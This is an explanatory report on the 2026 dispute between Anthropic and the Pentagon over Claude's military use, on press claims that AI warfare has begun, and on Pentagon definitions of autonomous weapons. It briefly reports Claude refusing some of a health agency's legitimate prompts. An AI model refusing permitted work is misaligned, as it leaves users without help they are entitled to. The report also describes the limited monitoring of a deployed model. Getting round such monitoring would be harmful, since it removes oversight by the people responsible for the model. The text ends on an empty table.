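# The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and the claim that AI warfare has already begun

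## What led to the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon?

The American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon are in a dispute over who sets the limits on the military's use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) began using Claude in 2024. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Within three months, journalists were citing the dispute as a sign that AI warfare had already begun.

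Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree far more about motives than about events. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. It is the most reliable account of what happened up to March 2026. Press reports fill some of the gaps, mainly about military operations on which the Pentagon has said little.

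### How Claude reached the classified networks

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to learn the patterns of language. It produces text, computer code or analysis on request. A user might give it two hundred intelligence reports and ask which mention the same vehicle. With access to other software, it can also act as an agent, completing a task with many steps without new instructions at each one. Such models make mistakes. They can repeat errors in their training data or behave in ways their developers did not intend, and the danger grows when a model acts with little or no supervision.

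The military got Claude largely through other companies' products. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, a data analytics company with large defence contracts, announced that they were putting Claude inside Palantir's AI Platform, on Amazon's cloud. The platform ran in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, which the Pentagon requires for cloud systems that hold secret information. Analysts used Claude there as one function within a larger program. Palantir also deeply integrated Claude into another such program, the Maven Smart System, which is the military's targeting and data platform (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

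From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built only for national security customers. When Anthropic announced them publicly that June, it said that, compared with its ordinary models, they refuse less often when given classified material, better understand intelligence and defence documents, and are stronger in the languages and cybersecurity data that these customers work with. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

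Anthropic kept very little control over Claude Gov after delivery, and the extent of that control later became a central question. On the commercial Claude, automatic safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does. Anthropic also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model already in service. Its remaining means of limiting use was the usage policy, which lists what a customer agrees not to do. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited the two uses that the parties later broke over, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted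 that this limit was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it.

### Where the software sits in the kill chain

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine usually has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, an analyst spots a missile launcher in a satellite image, works out its exact position and follows it when it moves. A commander chooses a weapon and approves the attack, an aircraft fires, and an analyst checks new images to see whether the launcher was destroyed.

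A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or describes targets for people who then decide. It can speed up every step of an attack except the firing, which a weapon does. As far as is publicly known, the military used Claude for decision support. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that language models did much of the analysis before attacks but did not fly planes or fire missiles. A source who knew how the military used Claude told CBS that its main task was sifting large numbers of intelligence reports, and that people still directed targeting. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, repeats Anthropic's list of uses (intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations) and adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put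 Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

The dispute over autonomous weapons was therefore about something the Pentagon might do with Claude later. The existing uses can still cause harm, because a wrong description near the start of the chain can go uncorrected until the strike. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns that the people who make the final decision may still accept a persuasive error, especially under the pressure of war.

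### From the 2025 agreement to the Maduro raid

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was a two-year prototype agreement, a type of contract outside the ordinary procurement rules, under which the company was to build working prototypes and tune them on Pentagon data. Relations were good at the time, and the Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the usage restrictions in force throughout.

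The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for generative AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing the Pentagon and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which people on both sides came to call its red lines. From 4 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails with draft contract language. The emails stayed courteous, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. Later that month Amodei published a long essay that called for "bright red lines" against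 abuses of AI within democracies.

On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that Cuba and Venezuela say killed dozens of their soldiers and security personnel. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two people who said the military had used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not establish what Claude did during the raid. A senior official complained to Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was involved, which caused "real concerns" that the company might disapprove. In an account relayed by Fortune (2026), an Anthropic official asked a Palantir executive, who took the question as disapproval. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir outside routine technical discussions.

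Michael said in a court declaration that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned the use of the technology during an operation. The court's account of the incident names neither Maduro nor Palantir. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence for the job, the legality of the operation or something else, and Michael pointed to no step that Anthropic took to stop the use. Neither side disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

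The Pentagon made its demand for "all lawful purposes" in autumn 2025, before the raid. These dates are undisputed, so neither the raid nor Anthropic's query can have started the quarrel. Some accounts still treat the raid as the origin, and the Congressional Research Service presents the demand as a result of the query. The query probably hardened attitudes, and Michael later listed it among his reasons for distrusting the company.

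By February the Pentagon also had a practical reason to want to end the dispute. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to let military users use their models without many of the usual safeguards, but only on unclassified systems. Claude was still the only such model available on classified systems, where the most sensitive work takes place.

### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth. By Heck's account, which the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said nothing about Claude being unsafe or insecure. The meeting ended with an ultimatum that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February. If it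 refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the Pentagon's partners. The designation is a legal finding that allows the Pentagon to exclude a supplier from its systems on national security grounds. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

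Anthropic publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it was free to choose another supplier, and he again promised a smooth transition if it did. He also observed that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that Claude was essential to it. This objection seems sound, because a government that fears sabotage by a supplier would not normally consider forcing it to keep supplying.

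Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, he announced on his social media platform, Truth Social, that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting a veto over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off or suspended their use over the following week.

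The United States attacked Iran on 28 February. Claude was still running on the Pentagon's systems, and the military used it in the opening attack and kept using it afterwards, according to two sources in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*. The Pentagon did not say what it used Claude for. The attack came only hours after the ban, according to Semafor's *US military is using Claude in Iran amid Anthropic feud* (2026). Using Claude did not violate any order, because both posts had allowed six months for the changeover, but it showed how much the military had come to rely on a product whose maker it was about to label a security risk.

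Michael's four-page memorandum setting out the risk is dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation in his post. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Anthropic received a letter notifying it of the designation, but the government did not give it the determination documents until after the company had sued. On the morning of 4 March Michael also sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would go to court and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost throughout the transition. He also apologised for the tone of an angry internal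 post that had leaked to the press the day before.

Anthropic had received two designations under different statutes. The first, under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, excludes a supplier from procurements for national security systems. Congress passed that section out of concern that adversaries might sabotage military computer systems. The second was made under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 supply chain security law. Both designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), the second barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, but they could still use Claude in work for other customers.

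Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) explains in a footnote that a company must challenge a section 4713 designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which cannot directly review a designation under section 3252. On 9 March, Anthropic therefore filed the petition in Washington and a separate suit, which also covered the two social media posts, in the federal district court in San Francisco. In both cases it argued that the government was punishing it for protected speech, had denied it due process and had gone beyond what the statutes allow, but it did not ask either court to make the Pentagon buy Claude.

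By late May 2026 neither court had reached a final decision. The San Francisco judge had temporarily blocked the measures before her, while the Washington court had declined to suspend the second designation. Three appeals judges in Washington heard arguments on 19 May. The government's lawyers said that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during military operations, and Anthropic said it could not do so once the Pentagon had deployed a model on classified networks. Newsday reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that judges could second-guess Hegseth on such a risk. The panel gave no date for a ruling.

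## What did the May 2026 coverage claim?

About a week after the hearing in Washington, the American technology news site The Verge published "AI warfare is already here". The article used Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to argue that AI is already part of how armies kill, and that armies are close to handing it the last decision humans still make. Other sites retold the article within days. Some did not clearly separate what armies do now from what they may do soon, and one got the history of a well-known film wrong.

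### The argument in The Verge

The Verge goes back to November 2017, when Branka Marijan, a senior researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, first attended United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as lasers designed to blind. Marijan recalls worrying about "the enablement of autonomy" rather than "Terminator-like figures".

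The article then makes five claims. Armies have used AI for decades. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, brought Silicon Valley into military AI work. AI now speeds up killing even when people take part in the decision. Nobody has yet developed a fully autonomous lethal weapon, but such weapons are close. Lastly, Anthropic's red lines are unusual for an AI company, cover very little and will probably not last.

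RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, criticises journalists for misunderstanding military AI but accepts the history given in this kind of coverage. It traces military algorithms back decades and treats Maven as the start of the present wave. It also cautiously supports the claim about speed. The US military reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, a pace that the three RUSI researchers think people could not have managed alone. They infer AI's role from that pace and from what they know of the software, and they add that the degree of human oversight remains unclear.

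The claim about the red lines is partly a description and partly a forecast. "Narrow" is fair, since Anthropic was keeping only two restrictions. "Unusual" is fair for 2026 because its rivals had relaxed theirs so far, but it would have been less fair in 2017. At the meeting Marijan attended, Sean Legassick of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, affirmed the laboratory's support for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), a campaign group's record of the talks. That ban would have applied to everyone, so it went further than the limit Anthropic wanted on its own product.

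The Verge also quoted Andrew Reddie, a security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, on Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, President Joe Biden's deputy defense secretary, signed an update in January 2023. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the first version, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that senior officers often speak of keeping humans "in the loop" but that official policy does not say so. By his account, Anthropic was not defending a rule the Pentagon already had, which matters for The Verge's argument.

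The headline depends only on the first three claims. An army that ranks its targets with software is waging AI warfare in an ordinary sense, even if an officer picks every target and a pilot fires every missile. Autonomous warfare, in which the weapons pick the targets, is a much stronger claim, and The Verge put it in the near future. The dispute involves both kinds of warfare, because the Pentagon already used Claude and the contract clause covered future autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's refusal to accept that clause shows that it wanted to keep the option of using such weapons, but is weak evidence that one was nearly ready.

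### How the retellings changed it

AInauten News' *AI warfare is already here* (2026), an aggregator's summary dated 26 May, loses this distinction. It says that Marijan describes the moment when hypothetical scenarios became real, and that "the imagined future is now". Since the scenarios in Geneva concerned lethal autonomous weapons, a reader would conclude that armies are now using them. But the only developments it mentions are drones with "autonomous features" and AI-driven targeting. A drone that flies itself home after losing its signal has an autonomous feature, as does one that keeps following a vehicle its pilot has picked out, but neither decides whom to attack.

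Two other sites reworded The Verge's statement that armies have not yet developed fully autonomous lethal weapons. AI Chief wrote that armies had yet to deploy them. TokenFeed wrote that such weapons "have not been confirmed deployed", which it called "a different thing". These are three separate claims. An army has developed a weapon once a working version exists, even if only on a test range. It has deployed the weapon once soldiers take it into the field, which can happen without anyone outside the army confirming it.

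The altered wording fits the evidence better than the original. Scharre's Foreign Affairs essay, *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, describes the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone whose maker claimed that it had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Nobody had independently verified the claim, but Scharre had no doubt that the necessary technology existed. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast from March, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss fully autonomous weapons "already being tested". If either account is right, "not yet developed" is too strong. It is safer to write that no army's use of such a weapon against people has been established beyond dispute. That wording leaves aside the ship defences that have been able to shoot down missiles automatically since the 1980s.

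TokenFeed also made a plainer error, describing Anthropic as "now negotiating" the terms of military use when the company was already suing the Pentagon in two courts.

### Others who drew the same lesson, and some who did not

The headline's claim had already appeared by 13 April, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre works, republished a *Foreign Policy* article under the title *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* says that "the age of AI warfare is already here" in a fairly modest sense. The US military had struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran, and its planners had used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble strike packages, which match aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. The article predicts that AI agents will come next, in work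 ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, used almost the same headline for an essay about Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven. The essayist was "a bit discouraged" about the chances of limiting the damage.

Several pieces used the Anthropic dispute much as The Verge did. In March, The Nation (2026) had already built an article around Amodei's two concerns. It noted that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had the Maven Smart System, and found it "hard to imagine" that the military had not used it to choose targets in the strikes on Iran's leaders. This is a reasonable guess, since the command had the software, but it is not confirmed. In June, the Wall Street Journal went further with *AI Warfare Is at the Point of No Return* (2026), which lists the "clash with Anthropic" beside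 a new executive order and the high-tech wars as signs of an arms race. The article opens with Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Vyriy. He accepts that arming drones with AI could end with robots killing people in 50 years, but thinks the Russians would otherwise do so within one.

In May, the Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review* also used the label, reporting on the appeal hearing under the words "AI in War". The judges asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's models, meaning that nobody can fully inspect how they reach an answer, justified calling the company a risk. They also asked whether the Pentagon had gentler ways to end the contract. Neither question bears on whether armies should use autonomous weapons, and a ruling for either side would not settle that issue.

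RUSI's researchers object to the emphasis of such coverage. They write that separate tools, automated to different degrees, each do part of the targeting work, and that no algorithm turns raw data into a finished, approved target by itself. They also think the attention to targeting has hidden changes in logistics, training, translation and cyber defence. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone counts more than 200 uses for AI. But they share one of The Verge's main worries, that because people and machines work at such different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions.

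Small Wars Journal (2026) published a sharper dissent on 29 April. It accepts that AI will enter warfare, autonomous targeting and mass surveillance, and argues that one company's refusal cannot prevent this. When a supplier declines, the government's requirements "migrate" to another. The article notes that OpenAI finalised its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exit, and adds that China's military is investing in the same capabilities without comparable ethical limits. In the article's view, the open questions are which rules will apply and who will enforce them.

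The argument about other suppliers is strong and is consistent with The Verge's own prediction that the red lines will not last. The article weakens it by referring to companies that "opt out of defense applications", because Anthropic had refused only two uses. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude also suggests that a refusal can at least cause delay.

### Who showed "Slaughterbots"?

Gigazine, a Japanese news site, summarised The Verge's article on 28 May. In its version, Marijan gave a talk that opened with "Slaughterbots", a short film about killer drones. The Verge had said only that some people at the 2017 meeting saw the film on the first day.

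Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, showed the video. According to Wareham, he did so on Monday 13 November 2017 at a briefing held by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *States convene to discuss killer robots*, the campaign's invitation to delegates and journalists, gives the time as 13:00 and the place as Conference Room XXII of the UN's Palais des Nations. Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, and ICT4Peace, a foundation that followed the talks, also place the screening at the campaign's event. Wareham's list of the other speakers includes the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh, who gave the introductory remarks, but not Marijan.

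The briefing was a side event, held in the same building as the talks but outside the formal session, so the film was never part of the states' proceedings. But the film shaped the press coverage, and Wareham calls it "central" to the reporting of those two weeks.

### The film and its purpose

"Slaughterbots" lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, walks on to a stage and shows off a drone that fits in his palm. It carries a camera, face recognition software and a small explosive charge. It dodges his hand, then flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in its skull. He tells the audience that $25 million would buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then get hold of the drones and use them to murder politicians and student activists. At the end Russell appears as himself and warns that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking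 technologies that already exist. The production company made every drone with computer graphics, including the one in the executive's hand.

Russell (2022) recalls joining the debate in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against killer robots. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the film grew out of frustration. A very senior Pentagon official had assured him, "with a straight face", that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried about the number of such weapons and had never been worried about a takeover.

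Russell argued that a remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so an attack with ten thousand of them needs about ten thousand trained people. He said autonomous weapons remove that limit, and compared them to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same operation for each one. An attacker could kill more people just by buying more drones. In his view, this makes small autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction, even though each one kills a single person. He did not object to the armed forces using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics or missile defence.

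### Scharre's critique and the reply

Scharre responded in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) says that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He did not deny that engineers could build such a drone, but he thought the film depended on four assumptions that were questionable at best. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), which quotes him at length, lists them: governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, no defence would work against them, governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists could organise attacks on a large scale.

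Scharre argued most firmly about defences. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down or ensnare small drones. He said the small drones in the film could be stopped by "something as simple as chicken wire". In the film, heavier drones blast through walls to let the small ones in, so Scharre proposed more layers of defence behind the first. He also argued that a treaty would not address the real danger, which was that terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as they could drive cars into crowds. A ban would not stop them from getting the parts. He doubted that a ban would even cover the drones in the film, because they pick out their victims quite precisely.

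Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all connected with the Future of Life Institute, which had paid for the film. They argued that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and that past treaties contradicted Scharre's view of bans. They said that expecting more security from an unregulated arms race was "wishful thinking" at best.

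The two sides were partly answering different questions about treaties. Scharre asked whether a ban would stop a small group from building a few weapons, which it probably would not, while Russell asked whether it would keep factories from making millions. Russell gave Crowder the example of chemical weapons, which are easy to make from recipes on the internet. The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every use of them, as attacks in Syria showed, but he credited it with ending mass production. Both men could be right and still disagree about whether a few crude weapons or a large supply of good ones is the bigger danger, and whether governments would ever build the large supply.

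In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted more and larger attacks like two that armed groups had just carried out, one with 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other with three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. He expected the drones to become more autonomous and eventually cooperate in swarms, but he did not think such groups were likely to cause destruction on a mass scale.

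### Which predictions have held up by 2026?

Scharre was right that defences would appear. In 2017 Russell knew of no effective one; the best he could name was a naval laser that targeted one fairly large drone at a time. Soldiers in Ukraine now jam drones, hang nets and send up interceptors, according to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 forum post. The nets resemble Scharre's chicken wire. But drones cause most of the casualties in that war, according to the same post, so the defences are far from complete, and Scharre's tone now looks too relaxed.

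The war has raised problems for what both men said about drone numbers. Scharre had considered the mass production of lethal micro-drones one of the film's doubtful assumptions. Tens of thousands of drones now fly on the Ukrainian front, though most are bigger than the film's and both armies aim them at soldiers and equipment. Russell had told Crowder that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, and that only someone with tens of thousands would have to make them autonomous. But Scharre says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that those drones are mostly remotely controlled, with little cooperation between them. Ukraine and Russia reached that scale largely by training pilots.

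Drones have begun to cooperate on a small scale. Vision of Humanity, a site about research on peace and conflict, reports that swarms in operational use range from several to several dozen drones, and that one soldier has directed more than 200 in demonstrations. These numbers roughly fit the gradual growth that Scharre forecast and are far below the scale of the film's attack on a city. Nobody has yet carried out a mass killing with drones that search for faces.

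The forum post explains that drones in Ukraine still need pilots because a battlefield is full of decoys, camouflage and friendly troops, and a drone that confuses the two sides is worse than useless. The attackers in the film don't have this problem because their victims are unprotected civilians, so the need for pilots in Ukraine doesn't show that the film's weapon can't be built. Russell thought a drone used against civilians could fail half the time and still serve its purpose. He estimated that a wartime crash programme could produce one in under two years. No government is known to have tried, so the estimate is untested. He also forecast that a ban by the end of 2027 was less likely than not, and that deadline is still a year away.

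## When is a weapon autonomous, and have such weapons been used?

Whether armies already have fully autonomous weapons depends a good deal on the definition. Governments have never agreed on an international one, and people arguing about Claude have mostly used the Pentagon's terms, from Directive 3000.09. Those terms classify a weapon by whether a person or the weapon picks the target, regardless of how advanced the software is. By this measure, some autonomous weapons are more than thirty years old.

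### The Pentagon's categories

The latest known version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying the particular target or group to attack, and engaging it means attacking it. If a commander sends a drone over a valley to destroy any tank it finds, the drone is autonomous because it chooses among whatever tanks are there. If a pilot sees one tank on a screen and marks it, and the drone flies the rest of the way alone, the drone is semi-autonomous because it attacks only what an operator has selected.

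Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised". They select and attack targets without human approval, but a person can stop the attack, for example if the weapon malfunctions.

People often describe the same differences in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must choose each target. A human on the loop watches and can stop the weapon. If the human is out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs "in" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on" with supervised ones and "out" with autonomous ones. This pairing is slightly off because the Pentagon also counts supervised weapons as autonomous in its glossary, so a gun that fires by itself is autonomous even if a sailor can switch it off.

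A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator decides what to attack, even if software finds, identifies and tracks possible targets, points them out to the operator, chooses when to fire and steers the weapon in. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile may be unable to distinguish the truck its operator chose from another one. The directive relies on tactics and training to make it likely that nothing else is in view. The missile is still semi-autonomous even if another truck drives into view and the missile hits it.

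An operator may also select a group of targets, though the directive is meant to keep such groups small. "A particular formation of enemy tanks" qualifies, but a particular model of tank does not. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article on the law and policy site Just Security, gives an example of how this could go wrong. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that may have belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that a person selected those tanks. The directive requires weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that their commander intended, but it gives no figures and does not explain when a scattered group stops being a group.

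### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise that judgement earlier, by studying the area, deciding that the weapon suits it and ordering its use. After that, as the Congressional Research Service explains, the weapon can operate autonomously. The 2023 text confirms Scharre's point that official policy does not mention a human "in the loop". Earlier Pentagon policy did not either, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

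The word "appropriate" is vague on purpose. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it "a flexible term" and explains that the right level of judgement can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A navy might let a gun fire automatically at missiles over the open sea but require an operator to approve each burst near a busy port. This flexibility suits a policy that covers everything from guided missiles to base defences, but it also means that an outsider can rarely show from the policy's text alone that a weapon allows too little judgement.

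The directive does set some firmer conditions. The military must test each weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits must break off or ask its operator for more input. The controls must make clear to a trained operator what the system is doing and how to switch it off. Everyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. But the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so the Pentagon does not promise the lowest possible risk.

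### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, but most of them need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development begins. A second approval is required before the weapon goes into operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Emil Michael, who exchanged contract drafts with Amodei and argued with Anthropic about autonomous weapons, was under secretary for research and engineering at the time, so he also had a say in whether the Pentagon developed such weapons.

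At the development stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that there are plans for testing. Government lawyers must have done a preliminary review. At the later stage, the officials need test results, trained operators, a full legal review and a way of monitoring the weapon once troops have it. An approved weapon must repeat this process if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

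These checks start fairly late, because formal development of most programmes begins only after a preliminary design review, and the directive does not treat tests, exercises or experiments as operational use. Engineers can therefore build and test an early prototype before any of the senior officials has ruled on it. If Bateman and Manson were right in March that fully autonomous weapons were already being tested, the tests did not necessarily break any Pentagon rule.

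Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base, or a crewed ship or vehicle, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a radio beam that stalls an engine

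A supervised gun at an airbase could therefore shoot down incoming drones without senior approval, but the Pentagon would need that approval to let the gun target people climbing the fence. This exemption could become more important as cheap drones spread. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth wants to reform the lengthy process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

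The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or any system that is not a weapon, such as the Maven Smart System. It also does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but Congress must then be notified.

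The public cannot tell how often officials have used any of these powers. When DefenseScoop (2023), a news site that covers the Pentagon, asked about the reviews, a spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The lack of any announced approval is therefore weak evidence that officials have not given one.

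### Can a weapon both decide and engage?

Andrew Reddie told The Verge that a system may decide or engage but not both. This misstates the directive. The Pentagon calls a weapon that does both autonomous, and an American commander can lawfully have one if it passes the senior review, gets a waiver or falls under one of the exemptions for defence.

His remark is closer to the truth about American attack drones. The easiest way to field one is to make it semi-autonomous, so that an operator decides and the drone engages. Just Security said it knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, nor of any direct Pentagon denial. But the article goes too far in saying that "a natural reading" of the directive is that the military does not currently authorise such weapons. The directive sets out how officials may authorise them, and its text cannot show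 whether anyone has done so.

### Has the directive changed in 2026?

President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and required the Pentagon to review it every year after that. As of early December, there was no publicly known revision or announcement that the Pentagon had missed the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, though it may no longer be in force.

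The order could lead to a revision either looser or stricter than the 2023 text. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it neither requires nor rules out human approval of each attack. Its general policy is that agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as able to be monitored and corrected as needed. Taken literally, that requirement would be hard to meet for a drone that flies beyond radio contact.

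The directive's 2023 text requires rigorous testing of any AI inside a weapon and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram it. It leaves the exact testing protocols to others and does not cover AI that works outside a weapon. *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, describes a gap that a revision might fill, but it is only partly right that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it.

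### The definitions applied to real weapons

The table applies the 2023 definitions to weapons from five countries. Several of these weapons are loitering munitions, which are drones that have a built-in warhead and can circle over an area before crashing into a target.

| Weapon | Who or what selects the target? | What engages it? | Can a person stop it after activation? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
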